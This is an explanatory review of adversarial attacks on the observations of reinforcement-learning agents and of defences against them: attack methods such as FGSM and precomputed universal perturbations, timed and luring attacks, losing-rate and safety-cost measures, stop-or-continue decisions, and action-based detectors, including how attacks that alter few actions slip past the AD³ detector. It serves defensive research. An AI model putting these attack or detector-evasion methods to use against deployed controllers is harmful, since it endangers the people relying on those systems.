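# Combining attack detection with mitigation in reinforcement-learning agents to prevent losing outcomes

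## Attacks on what a reinforcement-learning agent observes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a game, a road or a power grid. Researchers have known since 2017 that an attacker can make such an agent fail by slightly altering its observations. Some defences run a second program, called a detector, which raises an alarm when the agent appears to be under attack. Limiting the harm then requires a further step, called mitigation. Combining detection with mitigation matters most when a task can end in a definite bad result, such as a lost game or a crash, because a timely alarm may make it possible to prevent that result.

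### The agent and its task

At each step of a task, the environment is in some state, which is everything that is true of it at that moment. The agent receives an observation from its sensors or screen and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that the agent uses to choose actions from observations. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes this set-up with a model that strictly separates the state from the observation. An attack on observations changes what the agent receives without changing the state itself.

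The most detailed example in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) is Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. The agent moves one paddle and the computer moves the other. The episode ends when one side wins by reaching 21 points, and the return is the agent's score minus the computer's, so it runs from −21 to +21. The game produces 60 frames a second. Software shrinks each colour frame from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84, converts it to grey, and rescales the brightness to run from 0 to 1. The agent's neural network takes in four of these frames at a time because a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. The agent repeats its chosen action until the next stack of four is ready. The input is therefore 4 × 84 × 84, or 28,224, numbers. Papers on Atari agents often call this stack "the state", although the true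 state is whatever the game holds in memory.

Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much return is still to come. V(s) is the estimate for a situation s, and Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking action a in that situation and following the policy afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q value for every available action, and its policy is to take the action with the highest value. Tekgul and Marchal trained agents with DQN and two other algorithms, PPO and A2C, which learn a policy and a value function together. Without an attack, their DQN agent won all ten test games of Pong 21–0.

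### Why a small change alters the action

Suppose the network rates "up" at 0.80 and "down" at 0.78, so that a shift of just over 0.02 in the gap between them reverses the choice. Suppose also that changing any one of the 28,224 input pixels from black (0) to white (1) shifts the gap by only 0.001. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 can shift the gap by 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.28, by pushing every pixel in the harmful direction. This is fourteen times the original gap. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and would typically shift the gap by less than 0.002.

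The figures are invented and real networks are not this linear, but the sketch fits what Tekgul and Marchal observed. Random noise did not significantly reduce their agents' returns, even at sizes where carefully computed changes reduced them drastically.

Such a computed change is called a perturbation. Its size is usually limited by the perturbation bound, ε, which is the most the attacker may change any single element of an observation. At ε = 0.01, no pixel changes by more than one hundredth of the range from black to white, or about 2.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

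The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers and Huang and colleagues carried over to reinforcement learning, computes a perturbation r in one line:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), a))

Here x is the clean input, f(x) is the network's output for x, and a is the action the network picks for x. The loss ℓ grows as the output moves away from that action. Its gradient ∇ₓℓ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, not its size, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the full ε. The attacker then feeds x + r to the agent. Computing r takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

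Perturbing an observation does not change the game itself, including the position of the ball. Schott and colleagues separate these attacks from attacks on the environment's dynamics, which might alter the ball's speed. A perturbed observation can affect the future only if it changes the action the agent takes at that step. A defence could therefore cancel the attack for that step by restoring the right action in time.

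### Perturbations computed in advance

FGSM is awkward to use in a running game because it needs the complete stack of frames before it can compute a perturbation. By then the agent has already stored the earlier frames unaltered, so the attacker would have to rewrite them.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed before play, that misleads the agent on almost any observation. During play, the attacker only has to add it to each frame. In Tekgul and Marchal's method, the attacker records one episode, copies the agent's network, and keeps only the critical moments of the recording, where the network's ratings of the different actions are further apart than average. The pattern starts out blank. At each critical moment where the pattern does not yet change the action, the attacker uses an algorithm called DeepFool to find the smallest addition that does, adds it to the pattern,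 and trims the result to stay within ε. The attacker goes through the recording repeatedly until the pattern changes the action at 95% of the critical moments or the number of passes reaches a set limit.

Tekgul and Marchal compared three attacks of their own with two existing ones, FGSM and OSFW, the latter by Xiao and colleagues. "UAP" in two of the new attacks' names stands for universal adversarial perturbation. The costs are for the DQN agent in Pong.

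| Attack | What the attacker adds | Preparation | Cost during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A fresh perturbation for every stack of frames | None | 1.3 ms, plus rewriting stored frames |
| OSFW | One perturbation per episode, from gradients averaged over its opening steps | None | 5.3 s, once per episode |
| OSFW(U) | The same averaging on a recorded episode, reused in all later ones | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms |
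| UAP-S | A separate pattern for each of the four positions in the stack | 36 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-O | A single pattern, the same for every frame | 138 s | 0.027 ms |

Speed matters because the game keeps running while the attacker computes a perturbation. A new frame arrives about every 17 ms, and the DQN agent's own computation leaves the attacker 16.3 ms. Adding a ready-made pattern takes about one six-hundredth of that time. OSFW takes 5.3 seconds, or more than 300 frames, so the attacker must either freeze the game or let the agent play undisturbed in the meantime. Some attacks need even more computation; Schott and colleagues estimate that the most exact optimisation methods need thousands of backward passes for a single observation. A fast attack can perturb every frame without causing a stutter that would alert the defender.

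At ε = 0.01, each of the five attacks reduced the undefended DQN agent's average return in Pong from +21 to −19.8 or lower. Tekgul and Marchal report similar drops in two other Atari games, Breakout and Freeway, for every agent except the PPO agent on Freeway. UAP-S and UAP-O search for the smallest change that works, so at the same ε their patterns are fainter than FGSM's and harder to spot by eye.

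Pong suits a precomputed pattern, though, because its frames look alike and its games run similarly. When Tekgul and Marchal tried OSFW(U) on the varied photographs of ImageNet, it fooled the image classifier on at most 30% of them, compared with a published 78% for the method behind UAP-S. The attacks were also less effective against two simulated walking robots, where they needed a bound of about 0.2 to work well. Their explanation is that the attacks on the robots target the agent's value function, and a lower value estimate does not always lead to a worse action.

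### When the attacker strikes

An attacker with a fast method can perturb every step, as most of the experiments on Pong assume, but perturbing fewer steps leaves fewer traces. In 2017, Lin and colleagues described a strategically timed attack that perturbs only critical steps, where the agent strongly prefers one action over the others. In Pong, these would be the moments just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle, because a wrong move does little harm while the ball is flying away. Kos and Song used the value function to choose steps, attacking only when the estimated value rose above a threshold. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes work on air traffic control in which an attack at selected steps did about as much damage as a frequent one.

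In a luring attack, the attacker steers the agent over several steps into a chosen state, such as a car being in the wrong lane. In the "enchanting attack" of Lin and colleagues, a model predicts which future states the possible actions lead to. The attacker selects the course towards the worst of these states and perturbs the observations so that the agent takes the matching actions. Each action may look reasonable on its own, so the schedule of an attack affects how much evidence a detector has.

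### What the attacker can and cannot do

In Tekgul and Marchal's threat model, the attacker knows the agent's network, including its weights, and can read its memory (white-box access). The attacker cannot write to that memory, change the weights or rewards, reset the game, or return to an earlier point in it. The attacker can alter only the observation, and the perturbation must be small enough to escape a human observer or an anomaly detector. Of the five attacks, only UAP-S, UAP-O and OSFW(U) work within these limits at the speed of a live game. FGSM breaks the limits because it has to rewrite the frames in the agent's memory, and OSFW has to freeze the game or start late. Both serve as baselines in the experiments.

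Tekgul and Marchal assume that the attacker cannot write to memory, because an attacker who could would be able to sabotage the agent directly and would not need clever perturbations. Tampering with rewards is also excluded because it is an attack on training, and a trained agent no longer uses rewards.

It is a strong assumption that an attacker knows the agent's weights. Schott and colleagues treat white-box access as an idealised case that is useful for showing how much harm an attack can do, and they list ways to attack without it, such as training an imitation of the agent and computing the perturbation on the copy. Other black-box methods query the agent many times for each perturbation, which Tekgul and Marchal consider too slow for a live game. In their own experiments, they also make the attack easier by adding the perturbation to the small grey frames after processing. An attacker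 outside the system would have to alter the picture on the screen or in front of the camera, and the pattern might not survive. Wu and colleagues point out that changes in lighting and viewpoint can weaken adversarial images in the physical world. The Pong results therefore show what a near-ideal attacker achieves, which is sensible to defend against, but they probably overstate the danger from an outsider.

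Some attacks fall outside this threat model. Gleave and colleagues, among others, have trained opponents whose strange play confuses the victim in two-player games. The victim's observations are accurate, so a defence has no perturbation to find or remove.

### Training, detection and response

The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the agent on perturbed observations before deployment to make its policy more robust. Zhang and colleagues found that this can make training unstable and lower the agent's performance. The agent also remains vulnerable to universal perturbations, because an attacker can compute a new one against the retrained network.

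In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). SA-MDP training adds a penalty to the usual objective based on how much a small perturbation of the observation, within a chosen bound, could change the policy's action. This pushes the network towards choosing the same action for all observations close to a clean one. The method includes no detector, so an agent under attack continues to act without any warning.

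The protection depends on the bound, ε, used in training. The SA-MDP agents that Tekgul and Marchal tested were trained with ε = 1/255 (about 0.004), and larger training values produced poor agents. SA-MDP training may also reduce skill. On Freeway with no attacker present, the SA-MDP agent scored 30 and the ordinary DQN agent scored 34, but the two are not directly comparable because the SA-MDP network received one frame at a time and the ordinary one received four.

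Detection leaves the policy unchanged and looks for signs of an attack while the agent runs, either in its observations or in its resulting actions. Schott and colleagues describe the purpose of detection as finding perturbed observations and skipping them, which they say suits settings where the agent need not act on every observation. An agent driving a car at speed cannot safely skip observations, and an alarm alone does not prevent a loss, so designers have to decide beforehand how the system will respond. In recovery, the agent continues its task, usually with a replacement for the suspect observation. Alternatively, a fallback controller that is simpler or safer than the learned agent can take over. The system can also suspend the episode before its outcome is settled, which in Pong means abandoning the game before the computer scores its 21st point. Suspension does not improve the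 return and only reduces the losing rate, which is the share of episodes that end in a loss.

Research on these attacks is further along than research on how to respond once one is detected. Wu and colleagues, who review work from 2021 to 2025, count perturbed observations among the most extensively studied attacks on reinforcement learning. They sort the defences into five classes: adversarial training, competitive training against a learning opponent, robust learning, detection, and defensive distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the smoothed outputs of another. All but detection change how the agent learns. No class is devoted to the response, though some of the detection methods include a repair step. The five detection methods they cover were tested on Atari games, toy control problems, grid worlds, simulated robots and a flocking task, so the results are limited evidence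 for how well detection would work on roads or power grids.

Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences suit particular attacks and that no universal defence exists. They also find no common standard for evaluation. In most studies, researchers choose their own tasks and attacks and focus on performance, with little attention to safety constraints, computing requirements or the time available for a decision.

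## Measuring bad outcomes instead of lost reward

Most experiments on attacked agents report the average return, a natural choice because training maximises it. But when a task can end in a definite bad result, such as a loss, the average return does not show how often that result occurs, so a defender who wants to prevent losses has to measure them directly.

### The losing rate

Let L be the set of end states that count as bad, such as every Pong position in which the computer has 21 points. An episode has the losing outcome if its last state, s_T, belongs to L. The losing rate is the probability of this, while the average return is the expected sum of the rewards:

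losing rate = P(s_T ∈ L)

average return = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Some bad outcomes do not end the episode. For example, a car that breaks a speed limit keeps driving, and its last state may be normal. The definition still works if the state includes a record of past violations, or if the evaluator treats the first violation as the end of the episode.

A designer could instead subtract a large penalty from the reward for each loss. The average return would then depend partly on the losing rate, but it would still mix losses with ordinary performance. With a penalty of 100, an agent that loses an additional 5% of its episodes has the same average return as before if it also earns 5 more points of ordinary reward per episode.

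Rare losses take many episodes to measure. If an agent loses none of ten games, its true losing rate could still be as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate goes ten games without a loss about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1%, with the same 95% confidence, takes about 300 episodes without a loss. The losing rates that Tekgul and colleagues report for Pong come from ten games per attack.

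### Equal returns and unequal losses

Two defended Pong agents under the same attack can have the same average return but different losing rates. For example, agent A might win every game 21–18, for a return of +3. Agent B might win 60% of its games 21–2, for a return of +19, and lose the other 40% 0–21, for a return of −21. B's average return is 0.6 × 19 − 0.4 × 21 = 3, the same as A's.

An agent that averages +3 may lose anywhere from 0% to 82% of its games. It loses 82% if it wins 18% of its games 21–0 and loses the rest 20–21.

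The size of the fall in return is also a poor guide to whether an agent loses. Suppose agent C wins 21–0 without an attack and 21–19 under attack. Its return falls by 19 points, from 21 to 2, but it never loses. If agent D wins 21–20 without an attack and loses 20–21 under attack, its return falls by only 2 points, but its losing rate rises from 0 to 100%.

Tekgul and colleagues report a result similar to agent C's. They tested Visual Foresight, a defence that predicts the current frame from earlier ones and acts on the prediction if the real frame would lead to a different action. Under the UAP-S attack at ε = 0.01, the defended agent's average return fell from 21 to 0.7, but its losing rate was zero. If the agent had finished and won every game, its average return would be at least 1, so the two figures probably come from separate runs or include unfinished games.

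### Outcome measures in use

The right measure depends on the task, and all the common ones have gaps.

| Measure | What the evaluator counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost | Episodes that the opponent wins | Draws, abandoned games and the margin of defeat |
| Win rate | Episodes that the agent wins | Whether the other episodes were defeats, draws or abandoned games |
| Collisions | Crashes per episode or per distance driven | Near misses, severity, and accidents without an impact, such as leaving the road |
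| Falls | Episodes in which a walking robot falls over | Robots that stay upright by standing still, and harm they do while upright |
| Safety violations | Steps on which the agent breaks a limit | How many episodes contain a violation, and how serious each one is |

Win rate and losing rate add up to 100% only if every episode ends in a win or a loss. When bad outcomes are measured as falls or collisions, an agent can avoid them by doing nothing. An evaluator therefore needs the return, or another measure of whether the agent completed its task, alongside the losing rate.

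### Safety violations without a loss of reward

Safe reinforcement learning provides the best evidence that an attack can cause bad outcomes while the return stays high. In this setting, the environment gives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost is typically 1 if the agent breaks a safety limit and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the return while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold.

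Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, explain why an attack might raise the return. They call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the threshold. Every tempting policy must exceed the threshold, since no policy within it can earn more than the best one. For example, if an agent earns reward for speed, an attacker can make it unsafe by making it drive faster, which also raises its return.

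Liu and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks. In each, a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" either runs between two boundaries under a speed limit or moves in a circle. In the circling tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that is wider than the safe zone it must stay inside. The table shows results for undefended controllers under an attack designed to keep the reward high. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes from each of five training runs.

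| Task | Return, no attack | Return, attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |

The cost rose in all six tasks. The return rose in four, although the increases in Drone-Run and Ant-Run were smaller than the usual variation between episodes. The return fell sharply in the other two tasks, so an attack that breaks safety limits can also reduce the reward.

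Conversely, Liu and colleagues found that an existing attack that lowered the return considerably did little to raise the cost. On Car-Circle, it raised the cost less than random noise did. They suggest that an agent that performs badly may stay away from risky regions.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether an attacker could cause violations without inspecting or querying the controller. The attacker had 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a copy of the task environment. The experiments covered four car and drone tasks similar to those above, with episodes of up to 300 steps, and the driving simulator MetaDrive, with episodes of up to 1,001 steps. Fan and colleagues ran 50 episodes at each of three perturbation bounds.

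MetaDrive is the clearest case. The average return was 256.5 without an attack and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at the three bounds, but the average number of steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 per episode to 7.73 at the smallest bound and 11.93 at the largest. On the other four tasks, the average cost was at most 1.14 without an attack and between 54.82 and 256.62 at the largest bound.

The DroneRun result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Fan and colleagues point out that as the bound increased, the return under attack rose from 829.0 to 963.9 and the cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14. But the same controller scored 1137 without an attack, so its return under attack was still at least 15% below normal.

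Fan and colleagues credit two earlier works with showing that violations can occur without a fall in reward. One is by Liu and colleagues, and the other is the 2024 conference version of *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026). The evidence is not fully independent, because four of the five simulated controllers that Fan and colleagues attacked came from Liu and colleagues' public release.

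### From violation counts to losing rates

The losing rate cannot be calculated from these average costs. An average of 11.93 over 50 episodes means about 597 steps above the speed limit in total. The losing rate would be 2% if all of those steps fell in one episode, and 100% if every episode had about 12.

A total can also fall because episodes get shorter. On DroneCircle, Fan and colleagues found that as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The early endings reduced the total cost per episode even as the agent became less safe. MetaDrive has a similar problem because its cost covers only speeding. A collision ends the episode and adds no cost, so a car that crashes early may have a lower total than one that speeds slightly but finishes.

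Fan and colleagues corrected for early endings in a trial with a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. If the robot left the track, they counted every remaining step of its 300-step run as a violation. An attack on the robot's processed camera and motion data, at ε = 0.1, forced it off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while it stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack. Leaving the track is a real losing outcome, but these results don't show that reward stayed unchanged, because the robot's reward function also penalises leaving the track.

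Controllers trained this way may be fragile because they operate close to their cost limit. Liu and colleagues prove that, in tasks with tempting policies, the average cost of the best safe policy equals the limit. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, even random noise at ε = 0.10 raised the average cost on DroneRun from 0.0 to 128.8.

Leaving a safety margin makes controllers safer under attack but lowers their return when there is no attack, so a ranking by that return would put the safer controllers last. Fan and colleagues tested car controllers that a different algorithm had trained to drive more slowly. Without an attack, the slower controllers earned between 721 and 794, compared with 853 for the original. They had no violations under attack at bounds up to 0.10. One form of SA-MDP training reduced the cost under attack on DroneRun from 65.6 to 0.0, but this kind of training also lowered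 the return without an attack, in one case from 1137 to 553.

### What a risk-sensitive certificate promises

Experiments show only what particular attacks did, and a better attack might do more harm. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation within a stated budget. Existing certificates for an agent's overall performance mainly give a lower bound on its average return. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead bound the exponential utility of the return, R:

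U = (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0

Because β is negative, exp(βR) is largest when the return is low, so bad episodes have the most influence on U. When β is close to zero, U is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance. Making β more negative increases the penalty for bad episodes.

This measure distinguishes the two Pong agents with the same average. Agent A always scores +3, so its U is 3 for any β, while agent B's U is −12.1 at β = −0.1. A certificate that U is at least u means that no perturbation within the budget can push U below u.

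Li and colleagues do not state a bound on the probability of a losing outcome. One follows from Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, if every lost episode has a return of r or less:

P(losing) ≤ exp(−|β| · (u − r))

In Pong, every loss has a return of −1 or less, so r = −1. If an agent has a certified U of 3 at β = −1, it loses at most e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of its games. A certified average return of 3 guarantees only that it loses at most 82%. The strength of the guarantee depends on β, and a certified U of 3 at β = −0.1 allows a losing rate of up to 67%. The method also requires losses to have low returns. In MetaDrive, where the return barely changed as violations increased, even a strong certificate would provide little or no protection against speeding.

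The certificate also applies only to a modified agent that adds random noise to each observation before acting, and it holds with 99% confidence because it is calculated from sampled episodes. The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that the first perturbation affects everything that follows, but the assumption excludes attackers who perturb every frame, as in the Pong experiments.

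Li and colleagues computed certificates for two standard control tasks, Lunar Lander and CartPole, and for a machine-maintenance problem. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, including bounds on the average return, until the agents became too cautious. In the maintenance problem, a repair costs 2 before the machine reaches its worst condition and 5 afterwards. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in measuring its wear is less likely to change the decision.

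### Abandoned episodes

A defender who can suspend an episode faces a similar choice between a small certain harm and a larger possible one. Suspension also adds a third outcome, abandonment, to winning and losing, so a lower losing rate may simply mean that the defender abandoned more episodes.

Tekgul and colleagues count a suspended game of Pong as not lost and give it no penalty. Under this rule, a detector that raised an alarm at the start of every game would have a losing rate of zero, even though the agent would never win. They measure false alarms separately, which guards against this problem in their experiment, but the losing rate alone would not reveal it.

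If C_L is the cost of a loss and C_S is the cost of an abandoned episode, the average cost per episode is:

share lost × C_L + share abandoned × C_S

Suppose an agent loses 1% of episodes and abandons 30% with one defence, but loses 3% and abandons 2% with another. The first defence prevents two more losses per hundred episodes but leads to 28 more abandoned episodes. It is the better choice only if a loss is more than 14 times as bad as an abandoned episode.

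### When to stop

The same comparison applies during an episode. Let p be the probability that the agent will lose if it continues, given what the defender knows at that step. The defender should stop when:

p × C_L > C_S

Here C_S is the expected harm from stopping at that moment, including delay, any danger that stopping creates, and the value of the success the agent might have achieved. In a game where a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and an abandoned game 0, stopping gives up a win with probability 1 − p. The agent should then stop when p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when it is more likely to lose than to win. If wins had no value and stopping did no harm, the agent should stop at the slightest risk.

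Take a warehouse vehicle for which a collision costs $20,000 and an emergency stop costs $150 in lost time. Stopping is worthwhile when p exceeds 150/20,000, or 0.75%. Suppose that 5% of alarms are real, that the vehicle collides in 30% of the episodes in which it is really under attack, and that it collides in 0.1% of the others. After an alarm:

p = 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.016

The expected cost of continuing is about $319, so the vehicle should stop even though 19 alarms in 20 are false. Without an alarm, if p is about 0.1%, the expected cost of continuing is $20, so the vehicle should carry on.

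On a busy road, a sudden stop by the same vehicle might have a 2% chance of causing a $20,000 collision. This adds an expected $400 to the cost of stopping, for a total of $550, so the same alarm no longer justifies a stop. Responding to it would be worthwhile only if at least 9% of alarms were real, or if the vehicle had a safer response, such as slowing down gradually.

The rule treats each decision as final, but a defender may be able to wait. If the agent can continue safely for a few more steps, further observations may show whether the alarm is real. Waiting helps only before the point of no return, the last step at which stopping can still prevent the loss.

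## Detecting an attack from the agent's actions

Deciding when to stop requires evidence of an attack, which the agent's actions may provide. A perturbation does harm only by changing actions, so an agent under a damaging attack acts differently than it otherwise would. A detector that monitors actions does not depend on how faint the perturbation is or how the attacker computed it.

Tekgul and Marchal built the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³) on this idea. They observed that the probability of one action following another stays about the same across episodes without an attack, and that attacks disrupt this pattern. AD³ records which actions follow which as the agent runs, and raises an alarm when the record departs too far from normal. It does not analyse the image. Because it counts actions, it suits tasks with a short list of them, such as Atari games, but not robots whose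 motors accept any value in a range.

### Learning the normal pattern

Before deployment, the agent plays k₁ episodes in a safe environment while AD³ records every action. AD³ then estimates the probability of each action, b, given the previous action, a:

P(b | a) = (times b follows a) / (times any action follows a)

This is a bigram model, like one that predicts the next word of a sentence from the previous word alone. If the agent chooses "up" 1,000 times in the recordings and follows it with "up" 900 times and "down" 100 times, the learned probabilities after "up" are 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down". AD³ learns a table with one row of these probabilities for each possible previous action. During deployment, it builds a second table in the same way from the current episode and updates it after every action.

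To compare the two tables, AD³ uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes this as a measure of how one probability distribution differs from a reference distribution, and suggests it for noticing when a deployed system's data have drifted away from its training data. For a distribution P and a reference Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

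The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Take the learned row of 0.9 and 0.1 as the reference. If an attack makes the agent follow "up" with "up" or "down" equally often, the divergence is:

0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

In a clean episode, the proportions might come out at 0.88 and 0.12:

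0.88 · log(0.88 / 0.9) + 0.12 · log(0.12 / 0.1) ≈ 0.002 nats

The attacked episode scores more than 200 times as high as the clean one. A program can get one score for the whole table by averaging the divergences of the rows, giving more weight to rows whose previous action occurs more often.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the learned row as P and the attacked row as Q, it is 0.37 instead of 0.51, so a threshold is valid only for the order used to set it. A pair of actions that never occurred in the recordings has a learned probability of zero, which would make the divergence infinite the first time the pair appeared. A program therefore has to give unseen pairs some small probability.

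### From a score to an alarm

Even clean episodes differ a little from the learned table, so AD³ needs a threshold. The agent plays another k₂ clean episodes, and AD³ calculates the divergence at each step. It then sets the threshold to the p-th percentile of these values. At p = 95, 5% of these clean steps lie above the threshold. At p = 100, the threshold is the highest value from any clean step, so a single odd episode can determine it.

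AD³ ignores the first t₁ steps of each episode, both when it sets the threshold and during deployment, because a table based on few actions is unreliable. In the example above, a clean agent has a 7% chance of choosing "down" at least three times in the first ten actions that follow "up". Choosing it three times gives a divergence of 0.15, about 70 times the clean value of 0.002, even though there is no attack.

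After t₁ steps, AD³ checks the divergence over a window of t₂ steps. Tekgul and Marchal write that it raises an alarm if the divergence "exceeds the threshold th by r% or more" during the window. This could mean that the divergence must be a certain percentage higher than the threshold, or that it must be above the threshold for a certain share of the steps. The second meaning seems more likely, because r ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 in the experiments, which makes sense as a share. On that reading, a brief spike would not raise an alarm, since a window of 200 steps with r = 0.9 would require the divergence to be above the threshold on at least 180 steps.

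### Detection scores in three games

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD³ on Pong, Freeway and Breakout, with DQN, A2C and PPO agents in each game. They used the five attacks described earlier, all at ε = 0.01. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road as many times as possible, and in Breakout, bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

They measured precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of attacked episodes that set off an alarm. The scores come from ten episodes. In every case k₁ was 12 and k₂ was 24, so AD³ needed only 36 clean episodes for each agent. The window, t₂, was 200 steps in Pong and Freeway, and 40 steps for the DQN and A2C agents in Breakout.

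| Game and agent | p | r | t₁ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all three agents | 100 | 0.9 | 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 95 | 0.8 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.8 for FGSM, otherwise 1.0 |
| Freeway, A2C | 100 | 1.0 | 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway, PPO | 90 | 0.9 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 for OSFW, 0.6 for OSFW(U), otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout, DQN | 97 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.2 for OSFW(U), otherwise 0.7 | 0.2 for OSFW(U), otherwise 1.0 |
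| Breakout, A2C | 100 | 0.8 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.8 for UAP-S, otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout, PPO | 97 | 0.8 | 60 | 1.0 for FGSM; 0.8 for OSFW, UAP-S and UAP-O | 1.0 for these four |

The Pong results are perfect for every agent and attack, which is why Tekgul and Marchal could use AD³ to suspend Pong games before the agent lost. But ten episodes are too few to estimate recall precisely, just as they are for a losing rate, and the true recall could be as low as 74%.

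The choice of parameters may also have inflated the results. Tekgul and Marchal tried many combinations and kept the one with the best F1-score, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. Calculating an F1-score requires attacked episodes as well as clean ones, so although AD³ learns normal behaviour without examples of attacks, its published parameters were chosen using them. If they used the same ten episodes for the search and the final scores, those scores are probably too high.

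### Missed attacks and false alarms

Tekgul and Marchal attribute the missed detections in Freeway to the small share of actions that the attack changed. When OSFW(U) attacked the PPO agent, this share was as low as 20–30% in some episodes, and the agent's average return stayed high. They also found a low share in every other combination with low recall.

The KL divergence makes this problem worse because it falls faster than the share of changed actions. Suppose the attack in the earlier example affects only a quarter of the actions. The agent then follows "up" with "up" 80% of the time, since 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8. The divergence is 0.04 nats, less than a tenth of the 0.51 nats under the full attack.

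An attack can change few enough actions to escape AD³ and still make the agent fail completely. In Freeway, AD³ missed FGSM against the DQN agent in two of ten episodes. In the tests without a defence, the same attack reduced that agent's return from 34 to 0 in all ten episodes, which means the chicken never got across. The attacks that AD³ missed against the PPO agent were largely harmless.

In Breakout, the main problem is false alarms. An attacked agent loses the ball quickly, and Tekgul and Marchal report episodes as short as 112 steps. AD³ therefore has to begin its checks after 60 steps instead of 400, so early that even a clean episode's table may look abnormal. For most attacks on the DQN agent, AD³ had a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1.0. If Tekgul and Marchal used ten clean and ten attacked episodes, AD³ raised false alarms in four or five of the clean ones.

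OSFW(U) on the same agent scored 0.2 on both measures, so AD³ missed eight in ten attacks. Two true alarms and four or five false ones would give a precision of about 0.3 rather than 0.2, so the clean episodes in this test probably set off more alarms than those in the others. In slides for the ESORICS 2022 security conference, Tekgul and Marchal call AD³ "not effective in Breakout" and note its high false positive rate for the DQN and PPO agents.

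Short episodes do not fully explain the false alarms, because AD³ raised none for the A2C agent, which played the same game and was checked equally early. The A2C agent's play may have been more regular when it was not under attack. A designer therefore has to test the detector with each agent, even when the agents play the same game.

AD³ also ignores the situation in which the agent acts. In Pong, moving up twice in a row is right if the ball is above the paddle and wrong if it is below, but AD³ counts both the same way. It detected the attacks on Pong because they disturbed the order of the actions as well as their timing. A fault in the agent's sensors or an unfamiliar phase of the game could also disturb the order, so an alarm indicates unusual behaviour but not its cause.

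### Predicting a teammate's actions

A detector can account for the situation by predicting what the agent should do in it. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) does this for teams of cooperating agents with continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints. The attacker controls the actions of one team member, and the others try to work out which one. Each must be able to see or infer its teammates' actions but does not need their observations, which are often private.

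For each teammate, the observing agent runs a neural network that predicts the teammate's next action from the observer's own history of observations and actions. The prediction is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix describes how uncertain the prediction is and how the parts of the action vary together. If two joints normally move in the same direction, for example, opposite movements are suspicious even if each would be normal on its own. Kazari and colleagues trained these networks on 5,000 or 20,000 episodes without attacks, depending on the task.

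When the teammate takes an action, a, the observer calculates a normality score:

z = log(f(a) / f(μ)) = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here f is the predicted probability density. The score is zero if the action equals the predicted mean and becomes more negative as the action moves away from it. The same error lowers the score more if the prediction was confident.

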